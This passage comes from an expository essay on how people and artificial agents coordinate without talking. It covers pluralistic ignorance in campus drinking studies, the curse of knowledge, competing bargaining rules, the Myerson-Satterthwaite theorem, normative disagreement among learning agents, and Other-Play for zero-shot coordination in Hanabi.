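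In this experiment, 29 pairs followed a clear joint pattern for most of the game. Nine used the colours, nine took turns, and in eleven one player always pressed and the other never did, whether or not either of them thought it fair. Some pairs had a green and yellow die, and neither colour belonged to either player. Four of these pairs still divided the colours between them, and they could have learned who should press on green only from each other's moves.

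The formula doesn't represent a negotiation, however. It would fit equally well if a player just did the opposite of what her partner usually did in that kind of round. All the tallies start at zero, so the model also can't explain why one agreement might strike both players as obvious before they have seen any moves. The researchers decided which kinds of round to count, but a player needs the right frame to learn from her partner's moves. If she thought only of odd rounds, even rounds and colours, she would probably not see a pattern in his pressing for three rounds, resting for three and so on.

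Repetition can also let one player lead. Rasmusen imagines a game of 20 rounds in which both players earn the number they name if they name the same one, up to 100, and lose 500 if their numbers differ. Suppose they are stuck at 5, and each thinks there is a tiny chance that the other can only name 100. A player who names 100 once will convince her partner that she is such a person, and he will follow. Each loses 500 in that round and earns 1,900 in the other 19, for a total of 1,400 instead of the 100 they would earn by staying at 5. When the players prefer different matches, however, Rasmusen finds that the same uncertainty can make coordination harder.

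Even pairs with plenty of time may settle for less than they could get. Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2017), in *Real-time tacit bargaining, payoff focality, and coordination complexity*, let pairs claim items continuously for four minutes without talking. In one game, the players could earn at a rate of 8 each by keeping one item apiece throughout. They could average 10 each if one player held both items for half the time, then kept only the less valuable one while the partner held the more valuable one. In games like this, many pairs chose the simpler arrangement of keeping one item each.

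## Students who misjudge what the others want: errors about common ground

In the game with the coloured die, a player who misjudged her partner could find out from his next few moves. But watching other people can also mislead. Students at a party see one another drinking, and many conclude that the others are happier about the drinking than they themselves are. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when the members of a group make the same mistake about what the group thinks. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, stresses that the members are confident in their mistaken belief rather than unsure what the group thinks.

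The psychologist Daniel Katz reported an early case in a 1931 book with Floyd Allport. Most white college fraternity members told him that they had no personal objection to admitting members of racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out. They wrongly believed that most of their fellow members objected.

### Comfort on a scale of 1 to 11

In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published four studies of drinking at Princeton. They asked students how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Students from all four years rated themselves as less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. They also thought campus opinion was more uniform than it was. Over a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly imagined, while the women's did not.

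Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, asked new Princeton students the same two questions, with answers on a scale from 1 to 11. The 143 students they later followed up rated their own comfort at 6.98 on average and the average student's at 7.76. If these students were typical of their class and answered honestly, the two figures should have been about equal. The gap of 0.78 is small on this scale, and part of it may come from students who understated their own comfort on a university questionnaire.

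Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz had found a larger gap in 1986 by asking students to choose among five statements. Almost two-thirds chose, as their own view, a statement that accepted getting drunk occasionally if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 per cent chose one of two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60 per cent chose one of those two to represent "the general campus attitude". That phrase may have led some respondents to describe what the loudest students said. Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance* reports a 2025 class survey in which students said they smoked an average of 6.66 cigarettes a week and estimated that the typical student smoked 29.46.

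The 2023 review traces such errors to what people can see of one another. In a large group, the most visible members are often unrepresentative. Prison guards and inmates both overestimated how hostile their own side was to the other, and one study found that those with the most hardline views tended to see themselves as spokesmen. In a small group, people can see everyone but may interpret the same behaviour in different ways. A confused student who doesn't raise his hand in a lecture knows he is afraid of looking stupid, but he assumes the other students are silent because they understand.

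### An evening that nobody wants

Under pluralistic ignorance, virtual bargainers start from false beliefs about what the others want. Suppose two students each choose between an evening of heavy drinking and a film, and gain nothing if they choose differently. The gains below are illustrative.

| | Heavy drinking | A film |
|---|---|---|
| What each student would really gain | 3 | 6 |
| What each thinks the other would gain | 8 | 2 |
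| Nash product, using both students' real gains | 9 | 36 |
| Nash product, using one's own real gain and the other's supposed gain | 24 | 12 |
| Nash product, if both assume that any student gains 8 or 2 | 64 | 4 |

Given their real preferences, they should see the film. But each imagines bargaining with someone who loves drinking, so both go drinking. This happens even if each gives full weight to their own dislike of drinking. If they use only what they take to be common ground, the case for drinking is even stronger, because each student's dislike is private and so doesn't count.

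The students' choices are compatible because both students reason in the same way from the same mistake, whereas the two diners reasoned from different values and chose incompatible chairs. The students' false beliefs about each other can't be common knowledge, since nobody can know something false. But people can jointly take a falsehood for granted, and Lewis allowed that they can have common reason to believe one. A shared false belief can therefore be enough for coordination, though the outcome may suit neither party.

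Chater and colleagues describe two ways the simulated bargain can go wrong here. It may mispredict what the students would agree to if they talked, because an open discussion might reveal that they would all rather watch a film or play table tennis. Or it may predict the discussion correctly, but nobody would speak frankly in that discussion, so their real preferences would stay hidden.

To see how the second can happen, suppose a student who proposes the film gains 3 if the others accept and loses 4 in embarrassment if they don't. She should speak only if she thinks they are more than 57 per cent likely to accept. If she believes that they all love drinking, she will think acceptance much less likely than that and say nothing. The others reason likewise, and each takes the others' silence as further evidence that they want to drink. They end up planning to drink, as everyone predicted. Chater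 and colleagues add that people who think they know how a debate would end may never start it, and so may never discover their mistake. They present this as an implication of their theory and do not test it.

Frank talk would correct the first failure, but to correct the second, the students would need to reveal their preferences without anyone going first, perhaps by secret ballot.

### Tapping out a tune

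The students wrongly think that others differ from them. People also tend to make the opposite mistake of assuming that others know what they themselves know, which is called the curse of knowledge.

In a doctoral study at Stanford in 1990, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythms of well-known songs on a table while listeners tried to name them. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise about half the songs, but the listeners recognised 3 out of 120, or 2.5 per cent. A tapper can hardly avoid hearing the tune in her head, while the listener hears only knocks. She knows that he can't hear the tune, but she overestimates how easily he can recognise the song from the taps alone.

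The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named the curse of knowledge in 1989 and tested whether money would remove it. Some of their participants forecast companies' profits. Others, who had been told the actual profits, had to predict those forecasts. They should have ignored the actual profits, but their predictions leaned towards them. When participants traded assets whose value depended on the forecasts, the bias fell by about half. They still lost money because they failed to set aside what they knew. Students at the University of East Anglia made a similar mistake when they chose discs by values they could tell were private.

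The size of the effect probably depends a lot on the task. In another well-known test, people judged where a character would look for a violin that someone had moved while she was away. Those who knew its new location thought she was more likely to look there. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated this test with adults in 2014 and found a much smaller effect than the original study had.

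### Shared until proven private

Chater and colleagues argue that the curse of knowledge follows from the way people must represent common ground.

Once B has told A that he comes from New Zealand, both can rely on the inference that he knows who its prime minister is, but only if it is already common ground what New Zealand and a prime minister are. Those premises depend on knowledge of geography and politics, which in turn depends on other knowledge. If A had to confirm that each premise was shared before using it, she would never finish. Chater and colleagues conclude that people must take entire systems of background belief as common ground from the start. On this view, common ground may be psychologically more basic than individual knowledge. Noticing that she alone knows something takes A effort, and people often don't make enough of it.

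The regress shows that A must assume a large body of belief without checking it, but not that this body must include everything she knows. She could start with what any adult in her country can be expected to know and add to it when she has a reason.

Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall described such reasons in 1981. On their account, people infer common ground from a few kinds of cue:

- They are present together, so that each can see the object in question and see the other attending to it.
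- One of them has mentioned it to the other.
- They belong to the same community, and everyone in that community knows it.

Each cue depends on further assumptions, for example that the other person is paying attention or belongs to the community. But a single cue can establish a lot of common ground at once. If A learns that B works for her company, she can assume he knows whatever the company teaches new staff. She doesn't need to work out what he knows one fact at a time, so the regress never starts.

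Chater and colleagues also use Clark's examples of such cues, so the two accounts largely agree. They differ about what people do without a cue. Suppose A knows that the library closes early on Thursdays but can't remember how she found out. If people presume that their knowledge is shared, she will expect B to know this too until she has evidence that he doesn't, but if people need a cue to presume this, she won't assume either way.

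The experiments on the curse of knowledge support the presumption, as does the bananas game, where senders often ignored the wall. But senders marked the scorpion less often when the wall was up, so people do use cues, though not fully.

Pluralistic ignorance is harder to explain this way. A student who presumes that everyone thinks as she does should expect the others to share her doubts about drinking. The 2023 review notes that people tend to overestimate how similar others are to them, which psychologists call false consensus, and that a group can show both errors at once. Suppose three students rate their own comfort with drinking at 4, 6 and 8 and estimate the group's average at 7, 8 and 9. The more comfortable students give higher estimates, so each seems to start from her own view, but all three estimates are above the true average of 6.

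These students may therefore start from themselves, as Chater and colleagues suggest, and then overcorrect, because they can see the others drinking but can't see their doubts. The tapper, by contrast, corrects too little because she can't stop hearing the tune. A party also provides two of the strongest cues on Clark and Marshall's list, since the students are present together and belong to the same community. These cues make it common ground only that everyone is drinking, but each student also infers that everyone except her likes it.

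### Correcting the mistake

Errors that cause a visible mismatch are the easiest to repair. Chater describes two colleagues at a crowded conference. A sees B arrive, points to her own name badge and gestures towards the registration desk. B has already registered, so she smiles and holds up her conference pack. A sees the pack and stops pointing. If B had misread the gesture, perhaps as news that A had changed universities, she would have set off in no particular direction and A would have tried again. Chater says such exchanges involve continual checking, querying and clarification.

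This kind of repair takes only a few seconds, but both people have to respond. If B had understood and done nothing, A would have gone on waving and felt foolish later. Repair also requires a visible mismatch. The two students who go drinking see none, so neither has a reason to check.

People who notice that communication has failed may still mistake the cause. Chater and colleagues imagine an engineer who explains something to a manager in technical terms, wrongly assuming that the manager knows them. The manager may conclude that the engineer is showing off or being deliberately unhelpful. The researchers suggest, as a question for future research, that such mistakes may help keep groups apart, which would make people with little common ground less likely to build more.

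Conversation can prevent some of these errors by building common ground before anyone needs it. Chater and colleagues propose this as one reason people spend so much time in apparently idle talk. But conversation is slow, and interpreting what people say also depends on common ground. If two people are fixing a screw to a wall and one asks for "that one", the other will pass the screwdriver only because both know what task they are doing.

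Speaking plainly can also offend. If A insists that she is only showing B her book, she implies that he might otherwise take it, or that he is too clumsy to understand the situation. And when people conceal their views, they may repeat the supposed norm when asked. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises this problem for designers who want robots to learn a community's norms by asking its members. The robots could follow norms that many members would like to abandon.

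An announcement avoids the need for anyone to speak first. Schroeder and Prentice tried something close to this with 452 new students, who watched a short video and then had a 20-minute discussion in the groups they lived in. In some groups, the leader described the earlier survey results, and the students discussed why people misjudge one another's views. In the others, the students discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol.

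Four to six months later, students from the first kind of discussion reported 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 for the rest. The difference is large for such a short session, but the evidence for it is weak. The *p*-value was 0.05, and the analysis treated students who had lived together and attended the same session as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers reached only 143 students before an article about the project in the student newspaper ended the follow-up. University officials had objected to leaving some students without a discussion, so the study can't show how much students would have drunk without one.

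The discussion doesn't seem to have worked by correcting the students' estimates, because the gap between their own comfort and their estimate for the average student shrank about equally after both kinds of discussion. By the follow-up, the gap had fallen from 0.78 to 0.25, with average ratings of 7.06 for their own comfort and 7.31 for the average student's. Schroeder and Prentice think that students who heard about the survey felt less pressure to follow the norm, because they no longer believed that everyone supported it.

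Common knowledge could also explain the result. A student who privately learns that others have doubts about drinking may still expect them to frown if she refuses a drink, since they may think everyone else approves of it. If she learns it in a room with the people she lives with, she knows they have heard it too. Schroeder and Prentice didn't ask students what they thought the others believed about the group, so their data can't distinguish this explanation from their own.

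A cheaper method is to give students accurate figures for how much others drink. *(Mis)estimation of the modal number of desired sexual partners*, a paper on similar misjudgements about sex, cites some evidence that this reduces harmful drinking, and a failed replication. If the common knowledge explanation is right, sending each student the figures privately should reduce drinking less than reading them out to a group, even if both correct students' estimates equally well.

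## Two negotiators with different ideas of a fair split: when the bargaining rule is not shared

Students who wrongly believe that their friends love drinking can still coordinate, because they all reason the same way from the same mistake. But two agents may have common knowledge of every relevant fact and still simulate different bargains, because they disagree about what makes a bargain fair.

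Suppose A and B must each act, without talking, on one of three agreements. If they act on different ones, both get 0.

| Agreement (A's gain, B's gain) | Sum | Nash product | Gain of the worse-off party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| 7, 4 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| 5, 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

An agent who wants the largest total gain chooses (10, 2). The Nash rule gives (7, 4), and a rule that does the best for the worse-off party gives (5, 5). If A follows the first rule and B follows the third, she acts on (10, 2), he acts on (5, 5), and they both get nothing. Neither has miscalculated, and both would have preferred any of the three agreements to this outcome.

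A could learn B's rule and switch to it, but if B also switches to A's, they mismatch again. They also can't easily simulate a bargain about which rule to use. Choosing between rules here amounts to choosing between the same three agreements, so they would need a further rule, which they might not share either.

### Doubling one party's numbers

Even a shared rule may not be enough, because some rules' choices depend on the scale of each party's numbers. At the restaurant table, changing the scale changed which arrangement had the largest total but not which one the Nash rule chose. The worse-off rule also depends on scale. If we double all of B's numbers, the agreements become (10, 4), (7, 8) and (5, 10). The Nash rule still picks the second, but the worse-off party now gets 4, 7 and 5, so the worse-off rule switches from the third agreement to the second.

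If A and B both want to help the worse-off party but measure B's gains on different scales, A will act on (5, 5) and B on (7, 4). They need to share the units as well as the rule. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) traces this to a disagreement in bargaining theory. On one view, the numbers represent only each person's own preferences, so it is meaningless to compare one person's 5 with another's. On the other, they measure something concrete, such as what each person is willing to pay. The Nash rule fits the first view, while the sum rule and the worse-off rule need the second.

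A and B can skip the question of units by using the Nash rule, but only if they agree on what would happen if negotiations failed. That outcome affects which split the rule gives, as it did for the gangster and his side-kick.

### Two sets of reasonable axioms

The axioms from which Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived his rule are usually stated as these four, for parties who may also settle by lottery:

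- *Efficiency.* No other available agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- *Symmetry.* If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties gain equally.
- *Scale invariance.* Measuring one party's gains in different units doesn't change the agreement.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one does not, the parties still choose it.

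Only the Nash rule satisfies all four axioms. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced independence with monotonicity and showed that exactly one rule, different from Nash's, satisfies the new set. Suppose the options improve so that, for any given gain to A, B could get at least as much as before, while the most A could get stays the same. Monotonicity requires that B doesn't end up with less.

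The Nash rule can violate this. Suppose there are only two agreements, (7, 7) and (10, 1), plus lotteries between them. The Nash rule gives (7, 7). Now suppose the second agreement improves to (10, 6). The Nash rule then gives (10, 6), so B's gain falls from 7 to 6 because the second agreement became better for him.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives both parties the same proportion of the most each could gain from any agreement, and makes that proportion as large as possible. In this example, A could gain at most 10 and B at most 7, both before and after the change. B's expected gain rises from about 5.4 to about 6.3.

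But this rule violates independence. In the original problem with three agreements and no lotteries, its closest equivalent is to choose the agreement in which the smaller of the two proportions is highest. A's best possible gain is 10 and B's is 5, so the smaller proportions are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, and the parties should choose the second agreement, (7, 4), as they would under the Nash rule. Adding a fourth agreement worth (20, 1) doubles A's best possible gain, and the smaller proportions become 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.2. The parties should then switch from (7, 4) to (10, 2), although neither would act on the new agreement. Under the Nash rule they would stay with (7, 4), because its product is 28 and the new agreement's is only 20.

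If only A has thought of the fourth agreement, her private information is harmless under the Nash rule, but under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule she acts on (10, 2) while B acts on (7, 4). So what two agents need to have in common depends partly on the rule they use.

*Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that no rule can satisfy both independence and monotonicity along with the other standard conditions. Two reasoners who make no mistakes could therefore consider the whole matter and still prefer different rules. To argue further, they would have to show that one axiom is more reasonable than the other, and people have defended both since 1975.

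Agents may not need to settle which rule is right, however. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to use any of the four rules: the sum, the Nash product, Kalai and Smorodinsky's proportions or the gain of the worse-off party. Two of these select (7, 4) from the original three agreements, so choosing it gives her 3.5 on average, compared with 2.5 for the first agreement and 1.25 for the third. If B thinks the same about A, (7, 4) is also his best choice, giving him 2 on average, compared with 0.5 and 1.25. Both therefore choose (7, 4) without common knowledge of any rule. They do need roughly similar guesses about how popular the rules are. If A thought that 42 per cent of people in B's position add up the gains and the rest choose (7, 4), she would expect to do slightly better by choosing (10, 2).

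### A sale with secret values

So far, both parties have known what every agreement is worth to each of them. Now suppose A is selling a painting that B might buy. Only A knows her cost *c*, the lowest price she would accept, and only B knows *v*, the painting's value to him. It is common knowledge that *c* and *v* are independent and that each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

If they traded whenever *v* was above *c*, they would gain 1/6 on average between them. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no way of bargaining can achieve this. Their theorem applies whenever the two values are independent and vary continuously over ranges that overlap, so that neither party can be sure a sale is worthwhile. It says that no procedure can do all of the following:

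1. produce a sale exactly when the buyer's value is above the seller's cost;
2. leave each party, knowing his or her own value, at least as well off on average as without bargaining;
3. work without money from outside, when each party bargains in his or her own interest.

A short calculation shows why, at least in this case. If every worthwhile sale goes through, a buyer with value *v* trades with probability *v*. If he bargained as if his value were slightly lower, he would buy almost as often and gain slightly more from each purchase than someone whose value really was that low. To remove any advantage from doing this, the procedure must let his expected gain grow with his value at a rate equal to his chance of trading. His expected gain must therefore be at least $v^2/2$, which averages 1/6 over all values. By the same reasoning, the seller also needs 1/6. Together they need 1/3, but their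 sales create only 1/6 on average.

The best they can do is to trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. They then create

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} d(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{9}{64},$$

where *d* is the difference between value and cost. Each party now needs an expected gain of 9/128 to have no reason to exaggerate, so the sales create exactly enough for both.

One simple procedure gives this result. Each party writes down a price, and if B's is at least as high as A's, they trade halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, B offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and A asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. If the painting is worth 0.8 to B and 0.6 to A, B offers about 0.62 and A asks for 0.65, so they don't trade even though a sale could have benefited both. They miss about 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, but because these are the sales with the smallest gains, they lose only about 16 per cent of the possible value.

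If A simulates this negotiation as a frank conversation in which both reveal their values and split the difference, she will expect a sale at 0.7. But real bargainers would often fail to agree here, so an accurate simulation must include that failure. A can't run that simulation, because it depends on B's value, which she doesn't know.

She and B can both work out a deal that uses only what they have in common. Since their positions mirror each other, the obvious one is a fixed price of 1/2, with a sale if each separately accepts it. Both accept when *v* is above 1/2 and *c* is below it, which happens a quarter of the time and yields an average gain of 1/2. The expected gain is therefore 1/8, close to the 9/64 they could get from the best possible negotiation, and neither has to reveal anything beyond a yes or a no.

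This result supports Chater's claim about common knowledge, because the terms of the deal have to come from what both parties know. Otherwise they would have different prices in mind. But each party can safely use private information to decide whether to accept those terms. The problem also disappears if a sale is certain to be worthwhile. For example, if everyone knows that the painting is worth at most 1 to A and at least 2 to B, a price of 1.5 always works.

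### Agents that learned different norms

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when artificial agents bring different bargaining rules to the same game. They had in mind two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them, then let the systems meet. They used "normative disagreement" to mean disagreement over how to choose among agreements that would benefit everyone.

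In their simplest game, two players each choose a concert. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 and 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. The sum rule favours Bach and the worse-off rule favours Stravinsky. The Nash product rule favours deciding by a coin toss that both can see, which gives expected gains of 3 and 1.5 and so a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert.

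If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, a shared coin toss would satisfy every rule that treats the players alike. If one concert instead gave the players 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, the second player might prefer the latter, but no such rule would select it. Reasonable agents can therefore disagree only if there is some asymmetry between them, and even then only about some of the possible agreements.

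One of the learning methods trained an agent to follow a chosen rule and to punish a partner who seemed to be cheating. Another used no explicit rule and trained an agent to consider how its moves would affect what its partner learned. Stastny and colleagues tested pairs of agents that had trained together and pairs that had trained separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where only one outcome counts as cooperation, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In the concert game, the method without an explicit rule settled on different concerts in different runs, so agents from separate runs often failed to coordinate, even though nobody had given them different ideas of fairness.

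A second game took place on a grid with coins. Players could collect one kind of coin only by stepping on it together, which produced the largest total payoff but benefited one player more than the other. Each player could also take coins of their own colour alone. Some agents aimed for the largest total. Others subtracted a penalty for inequality from the total, so they sometimes favoured letting the disadvantaged player take a coin alone. A third group could follow either rule and switched if the partner seemed to be following the other one. On the scale below, 0 means that cooperation failed completely and 1 means the best possible result under at least one of the rules.

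| First player's rule | Second player wants the largest total | Second player is averse to inequality | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Averse to inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score was 0.12 with the two rules assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped, probably because the players have different roles. If the disadvantaged player takes a coin that she considers her due, a partner who only wants the largest total sees this as cheating and punishes her. With the rules swapped, she never takes the coin, so her partner has no reason to punish her. Stastny and colleagues did find that agents sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating.

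Making the second player flexible raised the figure from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first flexible raised it to 0.91. But a flexible agent that met a partner with only one rule ended up following the partner's rule. An A who will accept any of the three agreements gets 5 from a B who insists on (5, 5), while an A who insists on (10, 2) gets 10 from a flexible B. Each agent therefore has a reason to insist, but if they insist on different agreements, both get nothing.

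The networks were very small, with layers of 32 or 64 units, and the researchers chose the rules and wrote the switching procedure by hand. The agents also knew each other's payoffs, which Stastny and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The results are therefore better evidence about the structure of the problem than about how a modern system would behave.

### Bargaining with someone out of reach

Agents in a repeated game can notice a mismatch and try something else. In acausal trade, a proposed kind of exchange, the agents can't communicate or otherwise affect each other. Suppose A and B live too far apart for any signal to pass between them, and each could do something the other would value. A believes that B reasons much as she does. If she decides to do her part, she takes this as evidence that he has decided to do his.

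Many decision theorists reject this reasoning, because nothing A does can cause B to do anything. If A accepts it, she still has to decide how much to do for B, and she can base that decision only on a simulated bargain. Suppose the possible terms are (10, 2), (7, 4) and (5, 5), and each agent contributes only if it predicts that the other will keep to the same terms. If they use different bargaining rules, both again get nothing. Neither will ever find out that the trade failed, so they can't learn from it.

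Two problems would remain even if the negotiators shared a rule. Jesse Clifton, one of Stastny's co-authors, has described both for AI systems deployed by different developers. One is *equilibrium selection*. Two agents that play the concert game every week and follow the Nash rule can approximate the coin toss by taking turns, Bach one week and Stravinsky the next. But if A learned in training to start with Bach and B learned to start with Stravinsky, they will mismatch every week, even though each coordinates perfectly with a copy of itself.

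The other problem is *prior selection*. A prior is the probability an agent gives to something before seeing specific evidence about it. Suppose B threatens to do A 100 units of damage unless she hands over 20. She doesn't know whether he has really bound himself to do it, and she should pay only if she thinks the chance that he has is above 20 per cent. B believes she puts it at 40 per cent, so he binds himself and expects her to pay. In fact she puts it at 10 per cent and refuses, and he carries out a threat that neither of them wanted carried out. If they had started from the same prior, and B had known this, he would have known whether she would pay and made the threat only if it was going to work.

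Both are cases of not knowing one's partner well enough, but developers can do something about this in advance. They could agree on how their agents will choose among equilibria, or on how the agents will estimate probabilities from evidence that both can see. If developers could agree on everything, they might as well build a single agent, but an agreement that covers only the most dangerous encounters would still help. Agents that have never been in contact don't have this option. They have to get their priors from general reasoning, and there may be many reasonable ones.

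### Agreeing to cooperate, but not on what terms

DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that writers who expect highly capable agents to solve such problems easily are confusing two kinds of problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players agree on which outcome they would like to reach together and need only a way to reach it. For example, each could submit a program that cooperates if and only if the other program is identical. In a bargaining problem, the players want different agreements, so a promise to cooperate if the other does leaves open what counts as cooperating.

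A common suggestion is that an agent should demand a fair share and refuse unfair offers, more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni assumes for the sake of argument that everyone who demands a fair share has the same share in mind, though the three agreements show that this is already a large assumption. Even then, the suggestion works reliably only if nearly all other agents follow it too, or if they adjust their demands to the agent who does. He doubts that either condition holds. Two agents may endorse the same decision theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts. And an agent who refuses to adjust to others, for fear of exploitation, can't be very confident that they will adjust to it.

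The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to reach agreement. Each agent starts from the outcome it considers fair, then lists fallback outcomes that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other party. If it considers 100 each fair, its fallbacks might be 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Two agents whose ideas of fairness are not too far apart will find an outcome both can accept. This outcome wastes a little of the possible gain, but an agent that claims more than its partner considers fair ends up with less, so nobody gains by pretending to have a self-serving idea of fairness.

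DiGiovanni accepts that this procedure works once both agents have adopted it, but objects that one of them may not want to. Suppose B is confident that A will give way if the alternative is a fight. If B adopts the procedure, A no longer has a fight to fear and may demand more, so B does better to stay out. A could promise not to demand more if B joins, but it is hard to prove what one would have demanded otherwise. DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, but he claims that the arguments for being sure of this don't work.

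### Deciding before you know too much

Another proposed solution is updatelessness. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its information, even if the information makes another action look better. This can protect it from exploitation. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Suppose each gets 2 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. A driver who always responds sensibly to what she learns will swerve once she knows that the other has locked his steering wheel, so he has a reason to lock it. If he knows that her policy is to ignore this information, locking the wheel gains him nothing.

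Now suppose both drivers are updateless, so each chooses a policy based on a prior about what the other will do. With these payoffs, driving straight is best if the other is more than 11/12 likely to swerve. If both start out 95 per cent sure that the other will swerve, both drive straight and crash. DiGiovanni and Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, both make the general point that updateless agents still play an ordinary game of Chicken, only earlier and with less information.

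In the comments on Soto's post, Yudkowsky objects that updatelessness doesn't mean being afraid to learn. An updateless agent can learn anything, because it will respond only in ways its earlier self would have approved. Soto agrees, but replies that the earlier self must still decide which information its later actions should depend on. Too much dependence lets other agents exploit it, and too little can lead to a crash. The right balance depends on what the agent expects of others, so agents with different priors will choose different balances and may fail to coordinate. Soto compares this to agents who demand different kinds of fairness.

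Soto thinks it is a good bet that very intelligent agents will find a solution nobody has thought of yet when a task has a fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but not when it gets harder as the players improve, such as beating a copy of yourself. Smarter agents would be better at coordinating and also better at getting a larger share. This doesn't show which skill would grow faster, and he accepts that practical improvements might make the problem very small. Agents will carry out a joint plan if they all begin with enough confidence that the others will do their part.

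Another commenter suggests that agents should first try to coordinate on whatever is best for both. If that fails because the other driver has locked his wheel, they should sometimes drive straight anyway, often enough to make him wish he had cooperated. With the payoffs above, one time in twelve is enough, because he would then expect about 1.9, less than the 2 he would get if both swerved. This resembles the occasional boobytrap that kept players from defecting, and it also hurts the driver who does it. Against someone who never relents, he gets about 0.08 on average instead of 1.

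Soto replies that the other agent might have the same idea and punish anyone whose notion of fairness is too far from its own. If A sincerely believes that (7, 4) is fair, she will see B's insistence on (5, 5) as bullying and will sometimes refuse it to punish him. B, who just as sincerely believes that (5, 5) is fair, will do the same to her.

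## Artificial agents that meet for the first time

If two agents have different developers and have never met, they may fail to coordinate even when they want exactly the same result and don't disagree about what is fair. Chater expected this to be a serious obstacle for machines because they can't presume a common design and culture, as people can.

Chater's evidence about machines came from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The computer scientist Kevin Lacker had asked it nonsense questions, and it answered that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Chater concluded that GPT-3 mostly recombined text from its training data and wasn't trying to communicate. He also doubted that more data would help, since nobody has a vast record of people's waves and glances, and people can improvise signals for situations they have never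 seen.

We can infer little about later models from answers given in 2020, but the argument about a common basis doesn't depend on GPT-3. Two copies of one program share a design far more exactly than any two people do, so if a shared design is what makes coordination easy, copies should be very good at it.

### Nine good levers and a slightly worse one

Zero-shot coordination is the general problem of getting artificial agents to coordinate the first time they meet. Developers train the agents separately, then pair them for a task with no chance to practise together or exchange messages beforehand. The developers may agree in advance on a training method, but not on what the agents will do.

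Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers. They score 1 if both pull the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers.

The usual training method is self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. It soon settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1 every time. Agents from separate training runs may settle on different levers, so two of them match only one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. If both agents could see numbers on the levers, they might both pull number 1, but Hu and colleagues assume that the agents share no labels. Without labels, the agents can single out only the lever that pays less, so both should pull it and score 0.9. An agent should do so even if it thinks its partner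 is only 11 per cent likely to do the same and would otherwise pull one of the other nine at random.

Self-play never finds this answer, because two agents that train together can always do better. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, finds it by changing the practice partner. Let $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the average score when the first agent follows policy $\pi_1$ and the second follows $\pi_2$. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest $J$. Other-Play maximises

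$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right],$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. If both policies are "pull lever 3", relabelling sends the partner to any of the nine levers with equal probability, and the average is 0.11. If both are "pull the 0.9 lever", no relabelling can move the partner, and the score stays at 0.9.

Hu and colleagues then tried the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Each player sees the other's cards but not her own, and the two must build coloured stacks in order using a limited number of hints. The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. SAD, the baseline in the table, is a strong self-play method. The extra task trains an agent to predict which of its own cards it can play.

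| Training | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, the extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Two SAD agents could fail badly because one used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card" and the other took it to mean "play your second". Other-Play removes codes that depend on a particular colour, but not all private codes. For example, one Other-Play agent still used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

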